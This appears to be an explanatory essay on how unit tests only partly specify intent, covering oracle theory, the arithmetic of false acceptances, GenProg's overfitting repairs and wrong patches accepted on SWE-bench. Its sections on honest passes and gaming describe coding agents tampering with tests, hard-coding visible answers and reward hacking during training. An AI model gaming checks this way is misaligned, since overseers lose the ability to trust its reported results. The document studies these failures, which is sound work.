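# Unit Tests as Partial Specifications of What Code Should Do

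## What a test suite specifies and what it leaves open

A unit test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers write unit tests to catch mistakes and to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. Researchers now also use them to score AI coding systems, and developers train language models on whether their code passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this training practice as standard. People who rely on a pass for these purposes take it as a sign that the code does what somebody wanted. The reliability of that sign depends on the tests, who or what wrote the code, and how many versions they tried before one passed.

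### The parts of a test

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, divide a test into a setup, an input and an oracle. The setup prepares whatever the code needs, such as a database with a few records. The input may be a number, a mouse click or an entire file. The oracle determines whether the program's behaviour on that input is right. In most unit tests the oracle is an assertion, a line that states a condition and makes the test fail if the condition does not hold. In `assert is_leap(2024) == True`, for example, someone worked out the right answer, `True`, beforehand and wrote it into the test.

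A test suite is the set of tests that a program runs against, and a program passes the suite only if it passes every test. Intent means everything the requester wants of the code, including what nobody wrote down. If a wrong solution passes the suite, that is a false acceptance; if a right solution fails, a false rejection. (Many papers say "false positive" and "false negative".)

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a suite executes. A test can execute a line without checking everything the line did, so high coverage doesn't show that a suite is thorough, though coverage is easy to measure and people often read it as a grade. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test can execute every line and confirm that the result is in order without checking whether the original changed.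 A test can also falsely reject a correct solution by requiring one particular order for tied items when either is allowed. A stricter measure is the mutation score, the share of small, deliberately inserted faults that a suite detects. On *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a collection of 165 open-source applications, frontier coding agents working from detailed specifications wrote suites that scored below 60%.

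A programmer, or an AI agent that edits files and runs commands by itself, can run the visible tests while writing the code. Hidden tests are used only to judge the result.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check computes, and for code the check is usually a test suite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a teaching version a couple of dozen lines long. It writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if the run succeeds and 0.0 if it fails or takes more than three seconds. Li and colleagues put the same thing as a formula. Let a problem have $K$ tests, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it does not. Then the pass rate $r$ and the reward $R$ are

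$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y), \qquad R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model learns nothing from a problem if none of its attempts passes every test. Some developers have therefore used the pass rate as the reward instead. Li and colleagues trained three small models both ways and found no reliable gain from using the pass rate. Qwen3-4B solved 46.4% of the held-out problems on a single attempt with the all-or-nothing reward and 44.2% with the pass rate. Their explanation is that the pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right, because a crude shortcut can pass most of the tests and a program that needs only a minor fix can fail many of them.

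### A leap-year function

Suppose a function decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The function's test suite has three tests, which check that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 and 2000 are.

A program that returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests, and the tests execute every line. But it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. The tester adds 1900 to the suite, and the programmer changes the rule to exclude years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 1000. The new program passes all four tests but wrongly excludes 2400.

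| Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 | 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Divisible by 4 | no | yes | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| By 4, not by 100 unless by 1000 | no | yes | yes | no | no (wrong) |

A test suite accepts every program that gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs, whatever the program does on other inputs. Adding a test can only remove programs from this set, and many can remain. For example, there are $2^{9999}$ ways to assign yes or no to each year from 1 to 9999. Three tests of different years leave $2^{9996}$ of them, and a fourth halves that number.

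Testing is useful in practice despite this count, because nobody submits a random assignment of yeses and noes. People and models write rules that resemble the right one. They tend to make a fairly small number of typical mistakes, and a few well-chosen tests catch most of those. The value of a pass therefore depends partly on the process that produced the program.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of the general point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He argued from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them during its lifetime, but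 its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness requires looking inside the mechanism. In another essay, *Structured programming*, he argued that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies the remark. A tester can try every possible input to some functions, such as a leap-year function for the years 1 to 9999. Proof also has a limitation, because it establishes that code conforms to a specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. The essay's own sample specification was wrong for a list in which one value occurred twice, and its author noticed this only while checking the piece for errors.

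Even the exhaustive leap-year test needs 9,999 right answers, and the natural way to get them is to write another leap-year function. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input, which researchers call the test oracle problem. Testers can sometimes use a formal specification, compare the program with an earlier version, or check only for obvious faults such as crashes. When none of these is enough, they rely on a person, who may know about informal expectations that no document records.

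Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that returns true or false for some behaviours and nothing for others. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that covers every case and is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The expected answers in the three leap-year tests are all correct, but the oracle is undefined for 1900. Reading "passed all tests" as a verdict on the whole program is a mistake because it treats the undefined cases as correct.

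### How much evidence a run of passes provides

Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from that same use. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so the chance that the fault escapes all of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a fault shows up once in a thousand uses, a hundred tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%, and testing a hundred years picked at random would miss the error 47% of the time. A tester who knows the calendar would find it immediately by trying 1900.

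Solving the formula for the failure rate $p$ gives an upper bound. If $n$ tests have all passed, the largest $p$ that still has a 5% chance of producing that result satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so $p$ is roughly $3/n$. A hundred passing tests put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and getting below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Engineers use this method where the stakes justify it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor's shutdown software with a target of at most one failure per thousand demands. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 simulated demands in a row without a failure.

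Both formulas assume that the tests come from real use. The rule with 1000 in it is right for every year from 1601 to 2399, so it would never fail in a payroll system, but it might fail on the first day in a database of church records that includes 1600. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. Unit tests are almost never a random sample of that use, because programmers choose them by hand and often pick strange inputs on purpose. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguish tests designed to expose failures, which don't represent day-to-day operation, from tests that do represent it, which may seldom expose a failure. A hundred hand-picked tests may well catch more faults than a hundred random ones, but they don't support a claim like "the failure rate is below 3%".

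The formulas also assume that nobody selected the program for passing, and ordinary development violates this all the time. A programmer runs the suite, sees a failure, fixes it and runs the suite again. Once the fault is gone, Hamlet and Taylor point out, there is no reason to think that the tests which exposed it have any further significance. Littlewood and Wright raise a starker version of the worry. Even if nobody ever fixed anything, a system put through round after round of 4,603 fresh demands would pass a round eventually, whatever its true failure rate. A system that fails once per thousand demands has about a 1% chance of passing any given round, and so about a 63% chance of passing at least one round in a hundred. Their remedy is to make the next test depend on the failures so far. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, for example, their rule asks for 5,635 further clean demands,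 where the original test had asked for 4,602. (Their Bayesian calculation comes out one lower than the classical 4,603.)

### The share of accepted solutions that are wrong

An AI coding system can write a hundred versions of a function in minutes, and a script can keep whichever one passes the tests.

Let $c$ be the share of attempts that are correct, and let $f$ be the chance that a wrong attempt passes the suite. Assume for simplicity that every correct attempt passes. Then out of all attempts, a share $c$ are correct and accepted, and a share $(1-c)f$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

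$$\frac{(1-c)f}{c + (1-c)f}.$$

| Share of attempts that are correct | $f$ = 0.25 | $f$ = 0.1 | $f$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ = 0.5 | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| $c$ = 0.1 | 69% | 47% | 8% |
| $c$ = 0.01 | 96% | 91% | 50% |

A test suite that rejects nine in ten wrong programs works well on a task where half the attempts are right, but on a task where only one attempt in ten is right, nearly half the programs it accepts are wrong. To keep that share steady as tasks get harder, $f$, the fraction of wrong programs the suite accepts, has to fall roughly in proportion to $c$, the fraction of attempts that are right. False rejections raise the share of wrong programs further by removing correct solutions from the accepted set.

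Resampling until a program passes its tests does not make up for gaps in the tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew attention to how far repeated sampling can go, but it also warned that unit tests check code from the outside and can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) worked out the effect of these errors in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Retrying after a failure makes it more likely that the programmer ends up with a passing program, but it does not lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing cannot raise.

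Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on accuracy with unlimited retries on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Other researchers had already built extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests per exercise. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to judge whether those programs were correct. They drew at least 200 attempts per exercise and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment, even with unlimited retries. Much of the effect came from exercises whose original tests were poor.

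The share of accepted programs that are wrong also rises with the number of tries, even though each attempt is independent of the one before. Easy tasks get a passing solution within a try or two, so the tasks still open after several failures are mostly hard ones, where wrong programs outnumber right ones. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a small model of this to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time, the other 42% are hard and it gets them right 13% of the time, and the tests stop 75% of wrong programs. It follows that a program accepted on the first try is wrong 16% of the time. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so a program accepted on the second try is wrong 42% of the time, and one accepted on the third try is wrong 58% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one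 does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, even when computing is free.

The measured curves looked similar. When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for accepting a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The curves were much flatter for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not say why. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones solve exercises like these easily, so the percentages are dated. But the arithmetic applies to any task hard enough that most attempts fail.

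The more recent *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those of weaker ones. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because it concerns only $f$, while the figure they plotted depends on both $f$ and $c$. If a weak model has $c$ = 0.1 and $f$ = 0.1, 47% of its passing outputs are wrong, compared with 7% for a strong model with $c$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.3, even though each of the strong model's mistakes is three times as likely to pass. Better models probably make subtler mistakes, but a smaller share of their passing outputs will be wrong as long as they also make far fewer mistakes. On the hardest tasks they attempt, they may not.

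### Parts of intent that a suite can miss

The original HumanEval tests accepted some incorrect programs. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded every number down to an integer, and passed because the tests contained only integers. Another exercise asks for number words in sorted order, and the accepted solution dropped any word that occurred twice. The tests lacked inputs that would expose these errors, just as the leap-year suite lacked 1900. In principle, another test could close each gap.

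A test that compares one output with one expected value does not measure running time or power consumption, though Barr and colleagues count both among the things a tester can observe about a program. A slow program can therefore pass if it returns the right answer. One accepted HumanEval solution built its output in a loop that timed out on the larger inputs of the extended suite.

A suite that only calls the code also can't check its structure, including the names, comments and function lengths that will matter to the next programmer who opens the file. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow simple conventions, such as a naming style or a maximum line length, and found that programs that the tests wrongly accepted broke these conventions more often than correct programs did.

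Failure rates estimated from ordinary use do not measure security, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a function returns files from a public folder, but a file name containing `../` lets the caller read any file on the machine. Ordinary users never type such a name, so tests drawn from real use would correctly put the failure rate for ordinary use near zero, but an attacker can make the function fail every time.

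An agent can pass nearly all of a test suite without building what was requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents at Microsoft for a reusable library of interface components. Such components have to be tested inside an application, so the suite ran against a demo. One agent passed 221 of the 222 tests by writing a single large demo file and no library.

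### Honest passes and gaming

An honest pass comes from code that attempts the task without tampering with the tests or hard-coding answers to them. Gaming means passing by exploiting the checker. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms of gaming in software tasks: changing the machinery that runs the tests, changing the tests or their expected outputs, and writing code that fits the visible tests' sample inputs. An example of the last is a function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else, which passes all four tests in the leap-year suite.

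The rule with 1000 in it does too, although it was a sincere attempt, and the suite gives both the same result. Telling them apart requires reading the code or watching how somebody produced it, and the distinction is not always clear. *The Verification Horizon* includes among its examples of test tampering an agent that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests and then added a separate test file to check its work. That may have broken the instruction, but it looks more like diligence than an attempt to pass dishonestly. Ma and colleagues argue that their missing library was not a case of cheating or reward hacking (the usual term for gaming in reinforcement learning), since the agents could not see the source of the tests and did produce the behaviour that the tests checked.

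Hidden tests are a good defence against hard-coded answers, because an agent can't copy answers it hasn't seen. They are much less effective at catching honest errors, because a hidden suite also checks only a finite list of inputs. For example, a leap-year function that tests for divisibility by 1000 instead of 400 will pass if the suite doesn't include a year like 2400.

Many discussions of these failures cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *SpecBench* (2026) applies it to coding agents. On 30 systems-programming tasks, agents' scores on visible tests could substantially overstate how well their programs met the specification, and the gap grew with the length of the task. Some of the gap came from deliberate exploits, but more often the agents had built features that did not work properly together.

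The law covers both deliberate exploitation and selection, which call for different remedies. Exploitation requires something that finds the flaw in the measure and uses it, while selection happens whenever somebody keeps the programs that pass. When $c$ = 0.1 and $f$ = 0.1, 47% of the accepted programs are wrong, even if every program was a sincere attempt. Catching cheats would not change that figure. Only better tests, which lower $f$, or better programmers, who raise $c$, can reduce it.

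Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many thousands of times and changes the model as it goes. In GRPO, one of the two training methods that Li and colleagues used, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's reward, minus the group average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 3 attempts in a group of 16 pass, and one of the three is wrong in a way no test detects, all three still score 1 and get the same push of about +2.1, while each of the others gets about −0.5. The model becomes more likely to write the wrong program again, whether that program was an exploit or an honest mistake.

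## Early automatic program repair: patches that passed by removing behaviour

Researchers were selecting code by its test results well before language models could write it. An automatic program repair tool takes a program with a known bug and searches for a patch, a change to the code that makes the program pass its test suite. The best-known early tool was GenProg. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that it repaired 55 of 105 defects from eight open-source C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 each in rented computing. Three years later another group checked the patches and found a correct one for only two of the 105 defects.

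### How GenProg searched for patches

GenProg starts from a suite with at least one failing test, which shows the bug, and a set of passing tests, which represent the behaviour the program should keep. It records which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1, a statement that both kinds execute gets 0.1, and a statement that no test executes gets 0. GenProg then picks statements at random according to these weights and deletes them, replaces them or inserts other statements before them. It copies every statement it inserts or substitutes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program that lacks a check in one place often has it in another.

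In the 2012 experiment, the search kept a population of 40 candidate patches. Each candidate's score was a weighted count of the tests it passed, and tests that the original program failed counted double. For up to ten generations, the search kept the better candidates, swapped edits between them and added new random edits. It stopped when a candidate passed every test.

In *GenProg* (2012), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues define a repair as a patch that makes a program pass a set of tests. They knew that such a patch could still do damage, so for three repairs to web software they also replayed recorded traffic and sent 100,000 randomly generated requests, which exposed no new failures. The larger study produced 318 distinct patches, but they closely compared the repairs for only two defects with the human fixes and left a wider study of patch quality for later.

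### What the accepted patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair tries single random edits without evolving a population, and AE searches in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, whether or not the patch is correct. Other repair researchers adopted the term.

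| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported patches were not even plausible, and passed only because the scripts that ran the tests did not check the output properly. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, which is 0 if all went well. A patched program could write a ruined image, exit normally and pass. For the programming language PHP, GenProg used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script, which was itself written in PHP. A patch could pass by crashing the script, because GenProg read only part of the result code and a crash left that part at zero.

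Those patches passed because the checker was broken. More telling, only 5 of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right output on every test were correct, so 95% were false acceptances. Two of the four researchers were building a rival tool at the time, but they published a test that exposes the fault in each wrong patch they analysed, so anyone can check their verdicts.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, either removing a statement or block or inserting a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. Qi (2015), in a master's thesis with the same title, describes similar patches from GenProg's first papers. One was for `look`, a utility that prints the lines of a sorted file that begin with a given string. The buggy version could loop forever, and the patch made it exit before printing anything. The patch passed because the correct output in every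 test was empty. Another patch was for nullhttpd, a web server that an attacker could take over by sending a POST request (the kind a browser uses to submit a form) with a negative length. The patch removed the comparison that recognises POST requests, so the server answered all of them with an error.

GenProg's weights make such patches likely. If the failing test is the only one that uses a feature, the feature's code gets the highest weight, and deleting it breaks no passing test. Le Goues and colleagues had seen this happen with nullhttpd. GenProg disabled POST requests when no test covered ordinary ones, but found a repair that kept them once such a test was added. They thought the first patch not unreasonable as a quick fix, which may be right for a server under attack. Other deletions were plainly harmful, such as the libtiff patches that removed a faulty check for integer overflow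 and reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code.

Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that can only remove behaviour. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement, so it has fewer than 1,700 candidates to try per defect. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as any of the other tools. A plausible patch on these suites was therefore very weak evidence that a tool could repair programs.

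Deleting code was occasionally the right change. One of GenProg's two successes removed Python's handling of two-digit years, as the Python developers had done. But Qi points out that the developers had dropped a working feature on purpose, so there was no bug to fix. Kali's wrong patches also had some use, since they often changed the same line or function as the developer's fix, which showed a programmer where to look.

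### Whether stronger suites would have helped

Qi and colleagues tried to get correct patches by improving the tests. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the same defects with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. When they added a test for each of those two defects and reran GenProg, it produced no patches.

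In the notation of the previous section, the new tests reduced $f$, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, to about zero. But $c$, the share of candidates that are correct, was already about zero, so better tests could only replace wrong patches with no patch. That is still useful, because a wrong patch can be worse than none. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which programmers given low-quality patches debugged less well than programmers given none.

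One likely reason for the empty result is that GenProg could rarely generate the right change. *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* describes a rival tool, SPR, that could also make edits such as adding a condition to an `if` statement. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. GenProg's evolutionary search also had little partial progress to build on, because for most defects the unpatched program failed only one test, and no candidate could score higher without passing it.

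### Patches judged on a second suite

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues, including GenProg's lead author, Le Goues, measured the effect of the tests themselves, using much smaller programs. They collected 998 buggy versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated most of the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses code to find inputs, so that the suite executed every branch of the instructor's solution. A repair tool worked with one suite, and the researchers judged its patches on the other, much as evaluators now use hidden tests for coding agents.

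GenProg found at least one patch for 60% of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests, and RSRepair for 57%. Both tools accept only patches that pass every test they are given, but the median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data and does worse on new data.

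They also gave the tools random subsets of the instructor's suite, with a quarter, half or three quarters of the tests. Patches made with more tests did better on the held-out suite. The trend was statistically clear, but none of the relationships they measured was strongly linear. (They call the share of tests "coverage", which here means something other than the share of lines executed.)

The source of the tests had the largest effect. Patches that the tools built with the KLEE suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the KLEE suite, even though the KLEE suite covered every branch of a correct solution. For example, one assignment was to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. A student's version returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made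 the function return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the right answer.

| Input | Right median | Student's version | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (KLEE test) | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (instructor's test) | 6 | nothing | 6 |
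| 6, 2, 8 (instructor's test) | 6 | 6 | 8 (wrong) |
| 8, 6, 2 (instructor's test) | 6 | 6 | 2 (wrong) |

The student's version failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version failed two. Such regressions were common. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

Students overfitted as well. They could see only how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, and their final versions did not differ significantly from the tools' patches on the KLEE tests. The students were beginners working on tiny programs, so this comparison is weak evidence about professional developers. The human fixes in the GenProg collection were generally correct. Qi and colleagues suggest that a thin test suite may be good enough for developers because they understand the application and want the patch to be right, so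 they don't rely on the tests to rule out deleting the feature.

### Plausible patches far outnumber correct ones

A tool that can make a wider range of edits can find more correct patches, but also more wrong ones that pass the tests. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured both effects with SPR and a successor, Prophet. They excluded 36 of the 105 defects because those were deliberate changes of behaviour, and tried 16 ranges of patches on the other 69. For 45 defects, no range contained a correct patch, and for most of the rest, no range contained more than one.

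In most of the programs, plausible patches were hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. In PHP they were only tens of times as common, and for three PHP defects every plausible patch was correct. PHP had 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other program in the collection, and Long and Rinard attribute the lower ratio to its test suite. Other differences between PHP and the rest of the programs may have contributed, but the result agrees with the trend in the student programs.

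Prophet's standard search range contained correct patches for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The widest range contained correct patches for 24 defects, but the first patch to pass was correct for only 6. For 11 defects a wrong patch passed first, and for the other 7 the search found nothing within the 12-hour limit. Widening the search made the results worse because the tests were too weak to pick out the extra correct patches and running them on so many candidates took too long.

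### Ranking and filtering

Le Goues and colleagues, who built GenProg, wrote in 2012 that developers must inspect its patches. They noted that human fixes fail too, citing a survey of operating-system fixes in which 14–24% were incorrect, far below the 95% of GenProg's plausible patches that turned out to be wrong. On its publications page, Le Goues's research group, squaresLab, now asks researchers to use a newer collection of defects, ManyBugs, for future experiments. When Qi and colleagues wrote their paper, the ManyBugs maintainers had fixed the PHP crash problem, but the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes.

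Other researchers looked for evidence beyond the tests. SPR tries patches in an order set by hand, starting with changes to conditions. Prophet learns from past human fixes which features correct patches tend to have, and tries the most likely candidates first. When both searched the same standard range of patches, the first patch to pass was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both used the same test suite, so the improvement came entirely from what Prophet had learned from human fixes.

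Xiong and colleagues filtered plausible patches by comparing how the program ran before and after each one. A correct patch should change the runs that trigger the bug and leave the others much as they were. In one of their examples, a charting program crashed when it had no data, and the patch made the drawing function return immediately. The patch passed because the tests checked only that nothing crashed. But a test that had drawn a chart before the patch now drew nothing, and this difference revealed that the patch was incorrect.

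Their method also generates new inputs. These have no recorded correct outputs, so the method predicts whether an input triggers the bug by checking whether its run is more like those of the failing tests or those of the passing ones. On 139 patches from five repair tools, the method removed 56.3% of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones. The remaining incorrect patches still needed a human reviewer. Xiong and colleagues say the prediction does not solve the oracle problem, since it is unlikely to reveal a fault that the existing tests do not already show.

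Language models have since largely replaced this kind of search because they can read the code and a description of the bug, then write new logic. But a patch still commonly counts as a fix if it passes the tests, and wrong patches still pass.

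## SWE-bench: wrong patches accepted and right ones rejected

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of whether a language model can repair real software. The test's tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. Developers propose fixes in pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge into the code.

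### From an issue to a task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. SWE-bench then runs two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' patch (the reference patch, often called the gold patch), so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they check whether the agent broke anything that used to work. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

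In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it in most announcements of new models. SWE-bench Pro followed in 2025, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its tasks require larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files.

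In the original project, the hidden tests were written to confirm that one particular fix works. The developer who wrote them had no reason to anticipate the mistakes someone else might make in fixing the bug another way. The tests may also use a function name or an error message that the fix introduced, which causes no problem when the fix and the tests are added together. As a general specification, such tests are likely to miss mistakes the developer didn't make and to reject correct patches that make different choices, such as another function name.

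GenProg searched for patches by running the same tests used to evaluate them. SWE-bench agents can't run their evaluation tests, so when a wrong patch passes, it is usually because the tests don't cover the inputs on which it fails.

### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' patches

For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early count of wrong patches, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues read 251 passing patches from a single agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, and compared them with the reference patches. They attributed 31% of the passes to weak tests: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. In another 33%, the issue or its comments gave away the solution.

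Judging a patch by reading it is unreliable, though. A fix can be right even if it changes a different file from the developers' patch. One of their examples of an incorrect fix is a patch to Django, a web framework, that reverses a dictionary's keys, while the developers' patch reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, reversing a dictionary gives only its keys, in reverse order, so the two patches may well do the same thing.

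Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the code instead in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a paper for the ICSE 2026 software engineering conference. They took all 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory (which scored 62.2%), LearnByInteract (60.2%) and OpenHands (53.0%).

Wang and colleagues began by running each project's complete test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage that a different test file would reveal. Even after they set aside tests of layout, such as trailing spaces, between 7.2% and 8.4% of each agent's passing patches failed some test that the reference patch passed. One patch apparently encoded Django's session data in a form that an existing decoding function could not read. Running all the tests would have lowered the three agents' scores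 by 4.5 percentage points on average.

To find errors that no existing test reveals, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for an input on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests with each patch in place and records which functions call which. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that either contain patched code or lead to it.
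2. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code and examples of the chain of calls. It asks for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two rounds to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other, which removes tests that give random results.

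PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The developers' complete test suites had missed more than four fifths of these. Two existing test generators, which try to cover as much code as possible, found no differences in the 133 patches that ran on a compatible version of Python, while PatchDiff found them in 56.

One of the 260 was CodeStory's patch for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the check treated the unevaluated expression for a number's imaginary part as true even when the number was real. The developers' reference patch rejects a point only if the imaginary part of a coordinate is known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This fixed (1, 2) and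 passed the hidden tests, but SymPy then also accepted (i, 1), which both the old code and the reference patch reject. GenProg had often "fixed" bugs similarly, by removing the code that raised the error.

### Why a difference need not be an error

Wang and colleagues then examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong (28.6%) and 4 certainly correct (5.2%), and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%). Of the wrong patches, 11 broke something unrelated to the issue, 6 fixed only part of the problem, 3 made a harmful and unnecessary change, and 2 contained obvious mistakes, such as catching a type of error that the code never defined. Half of the 22 would have failed the project's complete test suite.

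Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the developers had included an unrelated change in it. The other two differed only on invalid inputs, for which nobody had defined a right answer.

One of the undecided cases involves Matplotlib, a plotting library. Users reported a crash when saving a figure to a file with Python's pickling feature, because one part of the figure, its canvas, could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves out the canvas, so a reloaded figure has none. The developers' patch makes the canvas available again after loading. Users reported only the crash, and leaving out whatever can't be saved is common practice. Whether CodeStory's patch is wrong depends on what users wanted to do with a reloaded figure, which they had not written down. PatchDiff can show that two programs differ, but it uses the developers' patch as its oracle, and other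 programs would also have satisfied the person who filed the issue.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. They extrapolated from the sample and added 23 wrong patches that the complete suites had caught but PatchDiff had missed. These wrong patches inflate the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). They counted every undecided patch as correct; if all of those were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

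### Adding tests to catch wrong patches

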